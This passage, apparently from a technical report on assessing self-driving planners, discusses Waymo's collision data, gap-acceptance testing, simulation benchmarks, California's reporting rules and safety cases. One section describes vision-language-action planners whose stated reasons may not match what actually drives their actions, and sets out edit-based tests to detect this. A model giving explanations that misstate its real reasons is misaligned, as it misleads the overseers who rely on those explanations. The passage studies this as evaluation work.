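In January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). First responders reported no injuries (Axios, *Robot vs. human*, 2026). Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully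 attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Federal investigators expect to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave near schools, especially at pick-up and drop-off times, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had approached at 15 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard over the same distance. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than $15^2 = 225$. A comparison that assumes the same approach speed for both drivers leaves out the effect of the planner approaching at 17 mph rather than 15.

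The problem extends beyond Waymo. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, argue that virtual scenario tests focus on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess good driving. A more cautious reference driver only partly solves the problem. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that an overly careful reference driver undermines the vehicle's mobility.

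Waymo's collision avoidance tests also leave out the main choice in our left-turn example, which is whether to turn in front of an oncoming van. The tests cover conflicts that other road users start, whereas a car that makes this turn starts the conflict itself.

### Measuring the gap a planner takes

A tester can measure that choice directly by varying the gap, which is the time until the van would reach the junction. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer intends the car to take gaps of 6 seconds or more and reject shorter ones. The tester simulates the turn 100 times at each of six gaps and counts how often the planner goes.

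| Gap | Runs in which the planner goes |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 4 of 100 |
| 4 s | 23 of 100 |
| 5 s | 69 of 100 |
| 6 s | 94 of 100 |
| 7 s | 99 of 100 |
| 8 s | 100 of 100 |

Plotted against the gap, these shares form an S-shaped curve, which the tester can fit with

$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g - g_{50})/s}}$$

where $g$ is the gap, $g_{50}$ is the gap at which the planner goes half the time and $s$ sets how gradual the change is. The fit gives $g_{50} = 4.6$ seconds and $s = 0.5$ seconds. The planner's 50% point is therefore 1.4 seconds shorter than the intended gap.

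The spread matters as well as the midpoint. A planner with a 50% point of exactly 6 seconds but an $s$ of 1 second would still accept 5% of 3-second gaps. With an $s$ of 0.3 seconds, it would accept about one in 20,000.

The tester can also turn the 50% point into a price. Suppose oncoming cars arrive at random, on average one every 5 seconds, so the rate $q$ is 0.2 per second. If the car lets a gap of $g$ seconds pass and then takes the first gap at least as long, it loses on average

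$$\frac{e^{qg} - 1}{q}$$

seconds. That is 7.5 seconds for a gap of 4.6 seconds and 11.6 seconds for a gap of 6. Suppose further simulation puts the collision risk at 1 in 5,000 for the shorter gap and 1 in 50,000 for the longer one.

At its 50% point the planner is about equally inclined to go or wait, as if it weighted 7.5 seconds of delay and a 1 in 5,000 risk of a collision equally. Ignoring the smaller risk of turning later, this makes one collision equivalent to about 38,000 seconds of delay, or ten hours. The intended gap implies 580,000 seconds, nearly a week. In the modular planner's cost function, 38,000 would be the revealed value of $w_r$ and 580,000 the intended value.

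The planner may be less careless than it appears, because it may be misjudging the van. Repeating the test at several van speeds helps to distinguish carelessness from misjudgement. At 10 m/s, a gap of 4.6 seconds is 46 metres. If the 50% point drops to 2.3 seconds when the van travels at 20 m/s, it is still at 46 metres, so the planner is judging by distance and ignoring speed. A tester can also add a car that turns just ahead. If the planner then accepts much shorter gaps, it has probably learned to follow other cars.

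### How many runs are enough

At any one gap, 100 runs give the share to within about ten percentage points. The fitted 50% point is more precise because it draws on all the gaps. These are approximate requirements at 95% confidence, assuming the curve above:

| What the tester wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The 50% point to within 0.44 s | 60 |
| The 50% point to within 0.14 s | 600 |
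| That the planner goes at fewer than 1 in 1,000 3-second gaps | 3,000, with no "go" among them |
| A collision risk of about 1 in 5,000, to within half its value | 77,000 |

Sixty runs would be enough to show that this planner's 50% point is not 6 seconds. Measuring how much the shorter gap raises the risk of collision takes over a thousand times as many runs, because collisions are rare even for a fairly risky planner.

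The runs also have to differ from one another. When Waymo repeated its whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, its collision scores usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. A hundred repeats at one junction mostly produce the same result. The tester should spread the runs over many junctions, vehicles and lighting conditions, and treat runs from the same junction as related when calculating the margin of error.

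### Textbook planners on a learned model's perception

If a planner fails many of these tests, developers still need to know whether its perception or its planning was at fault. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* investigates this by keeping the perception of UniAD, the jointly trained network from 2023, unchanged and replacing only the planner. It tries sixteen textbook planners, each combining one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the speed and position along it.

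The planners drove 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, which renders camera images from reconstructed real drives and inserts extra cars. Its HD-Score runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, road-keeping, time to collision, comfort and the fraction of the route completed. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher. The best scored 41.8, and its advantage depended heavily on what the inserted car did.

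| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the perception was good enough and the learned planner caused the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car. The cause of those crashes is unknown because the experiment did not include a run with perfect perception.

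Caution doesn't explain the textbook planner's lead, although it did set off more slowly. It gained 14.6 points in the scenarios where its speed was similar to that of UniAD's planner, but only 4.0 where it was much slower. Part of the lead may come from a flaw in HUGSIM's score, which doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. The nuPlan benchmark does penalise this, and planners that search for a path often lost points there for cutting corners through that lane.

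### Why open-loop scores mislead

The same study shows that an open-loop score can be a poor guide to how well a planner drives. The usual measure is L2 error, the average distance between the planned and human positions at set times up to three seconds ahead. Of the sixteen textbook planners, the one with the lowest L2 error (0.735 metres) scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, while the one that scored 41.8 had an error of 0.871 metres. On a slightly different version of the measure, a small network that used the shortcut described earlier, taking only the car's own motion as input, had an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.648 metres for UniAD's planner.

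Open-loop testing returns the car to the human driver's recorded position before each new plan. If a planner creeps forward slightly too early, the car therefore never reaches the middle of the junction, and the test does not show what would happen there.

Open-loop collision rates aren't much more reliable, because they can depend on how the test draws the car's outline. The planner with the lowest L2 error collided less often than UniAD's planner (0.14% against 0.53%) when the test used the car's true outline, but more often (0.75% against 0.28%) when it used a cruder one. Most of those extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test had put its outline in the wrong place.

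### Hazards edited into real scenes

A recording of a human driver does not show how to respond to a hazard that a tester adds later. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore score a plan against the hazard. They edited hazards such as a collapsed road surface or an emerging pedestrian into photographs from nuScenes, leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. A vision-language model chose suitable scenes and reviewed the edits, and people approved 163 of the 168 accepted edits they checked. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, covering 21 kinds of hazard.

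For each edited scene $i$, the team marks the region the car must keep out of and a required clearance $d_{\text{safe}}$. It sets $u_i = 1$ if the area the car would sweep enters the region, and otherwise measures the closest distance $d_i$. Four metrics follow:

- **Unsafe rate** is the share of scenes with $u_i = 1$.
- **Hazard clearance compliance** gives full credit for keeping the required distance and partial credit for less: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-u_i)\min(d_i/d_{\text{safe}},\,1)$.
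- **Hazard proximity response** is highest when the car keeps exactly the required distance: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-u_i)\,\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{|d_i-d_{\text{safe}}|+d_{\text{safe}}}$.
- **Counterfactual trajectory shift** is the average distance in metres between the plans for the original and edited scenes.

| Planner | Compliance | Unsafe rate | Proximity response | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
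| ST-P3 | 21.03% | 78.11% | 18.59% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 19.64% | 78.92% | 18.87% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 18.66% | 79.51% | 18.04% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 13.89% | 80.26% | 13.47% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 10.37% | 81.93% | 11.26% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 9.52% | 83.36% | 9.84% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 4.86% | 92.13% | 5.42% | 1.25 m |

Every planner drove into the forbidden region in more than three quarters of the scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most but was not the safest, so a planner that detects a change may still respond badly to it.

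The test scores a single plan, whereas a moving car would plan again as it got closer, so the figures do not show that these planners would crash four times out of five. Luo and colleagues also don't report how often the original plans crossed the same regions, so it is unclear how much the planners changed their plans to avoid them. The ranking may not carry over to closed-loop driving. VAD did much better than DrivoR in this test, but in HUGSIM DrivoR scored 35.3 and VAD 16.1.

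Compliance measures only safety, so a planner that never moved would score close to 100%. The proximity metric does penalise excessive distance, but it can penalise it more than a near-collision. A car that almost touches the hazard scores about 0.5, while a car that stops at three times the required distance scores 0.33. Luo and colleagues sensibly treat this metric as a diagnostic and base their safety comparisons on the first two metrics.

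### Scenarios written in temporal logic

Hazards that move need a different method, because an arbitrary attack may be impossible to avoid. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write each scenario as a formula about what must happen when. Part of the formula for a braking car is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,\,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}\,(\text{acceleration} < -3.5)$$

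The formula requires the car ahead to start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² at some time between 0.8 and 2 seconds ($\mathbf{F}$, "eventually") and to keep braking that hard for one second ($\mathbf{G}$, "always").

A language model drafts the formula from a description, and a program checks it. An optimiser then changes the other car's movement as little as it can to create an attack that would endanger a test car that did not react. Next, it searches for an escape that begins 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. It rejects the scenario if it finds none, so the planner has a way to escape in every accepted scenario.

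The team ran two learned planners in closed loop on 100 generated scenarios from each of two data sources, and on the same scenes before editing. A planner failed if it was at fault in a collision or left the road.

| Source and planner | Original scenes | Generated scenarios | Increase in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes, Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
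| CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad, Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |

These failure rates depend on how hard the tester makes the attack. When Zeng and colleagues required a sharper response to the braking car, Flow Planner's failure rate on the same nuScenes cases rose from 13% to 42%. A failure rate is therefore useful for comparing planners on one set of scenarios, but means little without the attack settings.

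The team also measured how extra caution trades progress for safety. After training on generated attacks with example responses, Diffusion Planner failed 34.0% of a set of critical tests. When it was trained on almost the same attacks, but with example responses that stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, it failed 26.7%. On the original, harmless versions of those tests, the planner's progress fell by a further 2.6% of the distance the recorded driver covered.

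The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that its data could represent. It produced none in which the test car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, because no recording with a turning car provided a usable starting point. The two planners took the positions of other road users as input rather than sensor data, so the results don't cover end-to-end planners.

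### Whether the simulator behaves like the road

All closed-loop results depend on the simulator. Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo re-enacts about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies and the same software. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one. A simulator that errs in this direction overstates the danger in an emergency stop. It might still be wrong about when a planner decides to turn, and tests with a pedestrian dummy can't replace tests with an oncoming van.

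Waymo now also generates whole scenes with its World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other drivers. Waymo says they can also replay a real drive to see whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. This is almost exactly what a test of the trade-off needs to establish, but the company's announcement includes no measure of how reliable the simulated result is.

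Raquel Urtasun, founder of the Canadian developer Waabi, told Axios in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* that the company's simulator had reached a "realism score" of 99.7%. The score is meant to reflect how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. Waabi calls its method "paired testing", which suggests that it runs the same situation in both and compares the results. Axios gives no formula for the score. If the score averages agreement over all driving time, a 1,000-second drive could score 99.7% with three seconds of complete disagreement, which is longer than the decision to turn takes. For the left turn, it would be more useful to compare the planner's 50% point on a track with its 50% point in the simulator.

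Two safety researchers interviewed by Axios were sceptical. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build and to validate a world model. Philip Koopman asked, in effect, where the ground truth is when "AI is talking to AI". The concern is reasonable, because a planner and a simulator that learned from the same drives can have the same gaps, as Waymo's Driver and Critic can.

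Simulated people also need checking, because turning early looks safe if the simulated van driver always brakes in time. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a driver model to 3,279 human lane changes on busy motorways. The simulated driver crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases when placed in the same conditions. A tester should therefore compare simulated drivers with recorded ones at the junction in question before relying on the simulation's collision risks.

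### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reasons that vision-language-action planners give for their actions may not be the actual ones. A car whose planner outputs "the van is fast, so yield" may be waiting because the car ahead is waiting. If the stated reasons were reliable, assessors could do much less testing.

Testers can check whether the van was the reason by editing it out of the camera images and leaving everything else alone. If it was, the car should now usually go, and the sentence should change as well. In a model that writes its reason before its path, testers can also keep the images and replace the sentence with "the road is clear, so go". If the path stays the same, it did not depend on the words. If the path changes, the sentence is worth monitoring, but a mistaken sentence could then cause a crash.

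ExceptionDrive's pairs of images would suit the first of these checks, and four of its seven planners build on vision-language models. However, Luo and colleagues scored only the paths, so their results do not show whether the planners' explanations match their actions. They found that written warnings can influence a decision. A general vision-language model picked an acceptable response from five options in 51.9% of the edited scenes, and in 70.7% when it also received a short description of the hazard from another model. However, the general model only had to choose a strategy and did not have to produce a path.

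With little extra work, the gap test can also check whether the planner's words match its driving. At each gap, the tester can record the recommendation in the planner's sentence along with the path. If the recommendation switches from "yield" to "go" at 6 seconds but the path switches at 4.6 seconds, the planner is describing the intended trade-off but driving according to a different one.

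## Reading disengagement, crash and mileage data

Simulation can show which gaps in traffic a planner takes, but finding out how those choices turn out requires driving on public roads. From 2014, the best-known public record of test driving in the United States was the annual disengagement reports that companies testing in California had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over.

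Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who initiated it. The company also reported the miles each vehicle drove each month.

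The last published set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles. The DMV's announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all commercial driving under deployment permits. Waymo's driverless cars alone had covered about 150 million miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026, so the reports covered only a small part of the automated driving in the state.

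### Why disengagement counts do not rank companies

Takeover rates depend heavily on the routes driven. Suppose a planner needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 1,000 miles downtown. A company that drives 90% of its test miles in the suburbs and the rest downtown would report 0.19 takeovers per 1,000 miles. A company testing the same planner with those shares reversed would report 0.91.

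Companies also give their safety drivers different instructions. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, set conservative thresholds for taking over and said its objective was "not to minimize disengages" but to gather data safely, Automotive Fleet reported. A company that wanted a low disengagement count could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Someone then had to judge whether safety had required the takeover. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the DMV dropped the reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the regulation's definition was much narrower. Since even the regulator read the rule that broadly, companies probably differed in how they read it too.

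An invented example shows how a timid planner can look better in these data. Two companies each drive a million miles and make 100,000 left turns across oncoming traffic, with a car arriving every 5 seconds on average. If a car reaches the junction at a random moment and accepts gaps of at least $g$ seconds, its average wait is $(e^{qg} - qg - 1)/q$ seconds, where $q$ is the arrival rate of 0.2 cars per second.

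| | Timid planner | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest gap it accepts | 12 s | 6 s |
| Average wait | 38 s | 5.6 s |
| Total waiting time | 1,060 hours | 160 hours |
| Disengagements | 50 | 200 |
| Disengagements that prevented a collision | 20 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The timid planner occasionally stops halfway across the junction, which is dangerous. The better planner drives at a normal pace, and its safety drivers often take over when they didn't need to. The timid planner therefore scores four times as high on miles per disengagement, even though its safety drivers had to prevent twice as many collisions and its passengers waited almost seven times as long. Safety drivers don't take over when a car is merely waiting, so the number of disengagements barely reflects lost progress.

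### California's new measures

California's disengagement reports have ended. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and they took effect the same day, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA – Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The adopted text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, instead requires monthly reports of system failures (section 227.56). Section 227.50, which used to contain the disengagement report requirement, now covers hearings.

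The new reports of failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage became compulsory 120 days after the effective date, which works out as 26 August 2026. Neither the old reports nor the new monthly ones seem to cover the almost nine months of testing from December 2025 to late August, though companies still had to report crashes during that period.

| Measure | What triggers a report | What it reveals about progress | What it reveals about safety |
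|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents reliable driving | Very little | How often hardware or software breaks down |
| Immobilisation | A driverless test car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to get it moving | Trips that fail, and for how long | Blocked emergency vehicles, stops on rail tracks |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Needless braking | Hazards noticed late |
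| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | Some kinds of obstruction | Law-breaking, where police are present |
| Miles travelled | Every month of testing | Nothing alone | Nothing alone, but it turns counts into rates |

The industry argued, fairly, that many disengagements happen for routine reasons, and the DMV accepted this. One clear improvement in the new rule is that companies must report a system failure even if their own simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

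But a planner that accepts a 4-second gap may be driving as it was trained to. If a safety driver takes over because the gap looks too short, the company can reasonably say that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition covered that takeover if safety required it. The new one may not, so it could leave out the cases that reveal most about how a planner handles risk. Much depends on how the DMV interprets "reliably performing" the driving task.

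Hard-braking reports have a similar gap. When a robotaxi turns too early, the oncoming driver brakes and the robotaxi records no hard braking. The speed threshold also excludes many city streets. Still, each report must include the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed. A car closing at 10 m/s on an object 20 metres away would reach it in two seconds if that speed stayed constant. A report with "no recognized object" points to a false alarm.

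Immobilisation reports provide the best new evidence about progress. They include how many minutes the car was stopped, how it was moved and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. They don't cover ordinary hesitation, so the timid planner in the example above could wait 38 seconds at every left turn without triggering a report.

The February announcement proposed the same measures for commercially deployed vehicles, except hard braking, which it limited to testing. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* says the December 2025 draft required deployed fleets to report quarterly.

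### How many miles are enough

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than disengagements, but the worst ones are rare. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a common benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its developer needs $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death, and each death that occurs increases the miles required.

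| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to get below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |

Those distances are only enough to show that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower, the developer needs about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement.

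Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to its public data hub. That is close to the first figure in the table, but the company says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. It doesn't list deaths separately, and it advises against using national benchmarks because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

Local figures considerably reduce the mileage needed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding motorways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, and 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to rule out a rate that high.

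Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the period studied and had no fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as the local human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and had a 33% chance of having none, so Waymo's record was very weak evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

### What a new release does to old miles

These calculations assume that the same driver covered all the miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, which the company pools because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo says most of the miles are recent because its mileage has grown so fast.

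Pooling data across releases shows how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it is a poor way to detect a bad release. Suppose older releases drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a new one drives 20 million miles at twice that rate. The pooled rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.64, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Showing that a new release is no worse, using only that release's own miles, takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect that in about a month, but it may well have changed the software again by then.

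Less severe crashes provide faster feedback. In 10 million miles, a release with Waymo's usual injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles would have about 7 injury crashes, and a release at the human benchmark would have about 38. Those two are easy to tell apart, but a doubling of Waymo's usual rate is harder to detect. If Waymo investigated whenever it saw 12 or more injury crashes, it would have a false alarm about 4% of the time and would still miss a doubling about 31% of the time.

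Retraining an end-to-end planner makes the problem worse, because new training data about cyclists might change how the car turns left. With a modular stack, engineers can check that the turning logic and its weights haven't changed. Developers could count old miles partially, but they need a basis for choosing the fraction, which the gap test from the previous section could provide. If the new release takes the same gaps as the old one across many junctions and vehicle speeds, the old record of turns remains relevant. If the 50% point has moved by a second, the developer should largely disregard that record.

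### Waymo against human drivers

Despite these limits, the comparisons of Waymo with human drivers are impressive. The most useful recent ones are the IIHS study (a preprint submitted to a journal) and Waymo's own data hub.

| | IIHS study | Waymo's data hub |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes across whole urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the places Waymo drives |
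| Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%) | Not a headline measure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower (68–89%) | 82% lower |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | Not compared | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | Not compared | 95% lower |

Both leave out motorways. The data hub's 95% reduction for serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, an exact confidence interval for a count of 3 gives a reduction of between about 85% and 99%. Waymo takes this measure from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it gets the report, so the count could rise. Even if it doubled to 6, the reduction would be about 90%.

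The data hub uses methods from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles, and its newer totals cover almost five times that distance. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes further peer-reviewed work by the company that accounts for time of day as well as location. Adjusting for time of day could favour Waymo, because human crash rates rise late at night and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

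### How the benchmark changes the result

Until June 2025, companies like Waymo had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The threshold is now closer to the usual one for police reports, but the IIHS study uses crashes from before the change, so Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles, including some from other companies. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and counted each maybe as a yes.

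This test is subjective, but the researchers checked their judgements against police involvement, which the federal reports mention in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and only 16% of those they judged too minor. This suggests their judgements were sensible and, if anything, slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

For injuries, Waymo instead accepts an official estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to account for them. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, removing the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

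Location makes a larger difference. In San Francisco, the IIHS study found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the denser streets where its cars drive and corrects for unreported crashes. This makes it closer to a like-for-like comparison, but readers should know that the two benchmarks differ by a factor of about five. Even the combination least favorable to Waymo, its own injury count against the IIHS benchmark, puts its injury crash rate about 47% below that of human drivers there.

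The results are less certain for particular cities and road users. In Austin, the IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. For cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three crashes. The data hub covers far more miles and includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the benchmark rate, so the earlier cyclist ratio was probably noise.

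Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag result is almost the same as the injury result, so empty cars can explain only part of the reduction.

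Empty driving also adds traffic. At the data hub's rates, replacing one mile of human driving with robotaxi travel reduces injury crashes if it takes fewer than about 5.6 robotaxi miles, including empty ones. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, every robotaxi mile adds a little risk.

A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the point in its headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. IIHS president David Harkey describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

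Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver would be a better comparison, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Based on the IIHS result, they would match Waymo only if they crashed 68% less often than the local average.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. A peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, covered 3.8 million Waymo miles. It found 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence bound, the true rate of bodily injury claims could still be as high as about 0.79 per million miles.

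A later study, also with Waymo's involvement, covered about 25 million miles. Waymo's hub describes that study as still under peer review and summarises the results:

| Human benchmark | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Vehicles from model years 2018–2021 | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The hub lists all four differences as statistically significant but gives no intervals. The second row counters the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer. Because the data are liability claims, they also come closer than crash counts to measuring the harm a driver is responsible for. But they miss any harm that nobody claims for, as may happen when a car startles another driver into a ditch. The data also cover less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

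### Companies that publish less

Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies published little or no mileage. They found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that were possibly worth reporting to the police, but without enough mileage data they couldn't tell whether that was many or few. The United States has no national requirement to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend one, with monthly figures for each location that separate driverless from supervised driving.

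Tesla has to report crashes to the federal government, and TechRadar has put its robotaxi fleet at one million unsupervised miles. At Waymo's human benchmark, a fleet no safer than people would have an 81% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash, so a record without one would be almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury. Tesla has far more miles with a human supervising, but those measure how well the software and the supervisor drive together, because a supervisor who stops a reckless turn can prevent a crash the planner would have caused.

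California's monthly mileage reports should help with companies that test there. They give mileage for each vehicle and list driverless testing separately from testing with a safety driver.

### What a good record says about the planner's objective

A low crash rate rules out some objectives. In the gap test, a planner that accepted 4.6-second gaps had a collision risk of 1 in 5,000 per turn. If it made one such turn every 10 miles, it would have 20 collisions per million miles from left turns alone. Waymo's injury-crash rate for all kinds of driving is 0.67 per million miles, and it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted from the benchmark. A fleet that routinely took such risks would be very unlikely to have crash rates this low.

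The same figures are compatible with many other objectives, including some that nobody intended. A planner that had learned to follow the car ahead could have an excellent record among sensible drivers. Crash statistics also measure the whole service, so a runtime guard or a remote operator might be preventing the crashes. The statistics cover only the conditions the service has operated in. Waymo's comparison cities, for example, get no appreciable snow.

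Crash data also do little to reveal excessive caution. If Waymo's cars waited for 12-second gaps where 6 seconds would do, their crash rate would be just as good or better. Rear-end crashes provide a partial check, because a car that stops without good reason should get hit from behind more often. The IIHS study found that human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended one another, though the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's hub shows a 48% reduction in rear-end injury crashes, about half the reduction it shows at junctions. Excessive hesitation might account for some of that difference, but even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind.

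Waymo could settle much of this with data it almost certainly has. Its cars record the traffic around them, so for each major release the company could publish the gaps its cars accepted and refused at left turns, the crashes that followed, and the time passengers spent waiting. Outsiders could then estimate from real traffic how heavily the planner weighs delay, instead of guessing from the absence of crashes.

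## Assembling the safety case

Neither crash records nor simulation scores are enough to establish a planner's objective, so a developer has to combine them with reward audits and gap tests in a safety case. Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* why Aurora, an American developer of self-driving vehicles, uses safety cases. They write that evidence is "simply trivia" unless it supports a claim, and that claims are baseless without evidence. Oil, rail, aviation and nuclear companies wrote safety cases long before developers of self-driving cars did.

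### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in central Phoenix", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels, and it has to establish that the narrower claims, taken together, are enough to support the broader one.

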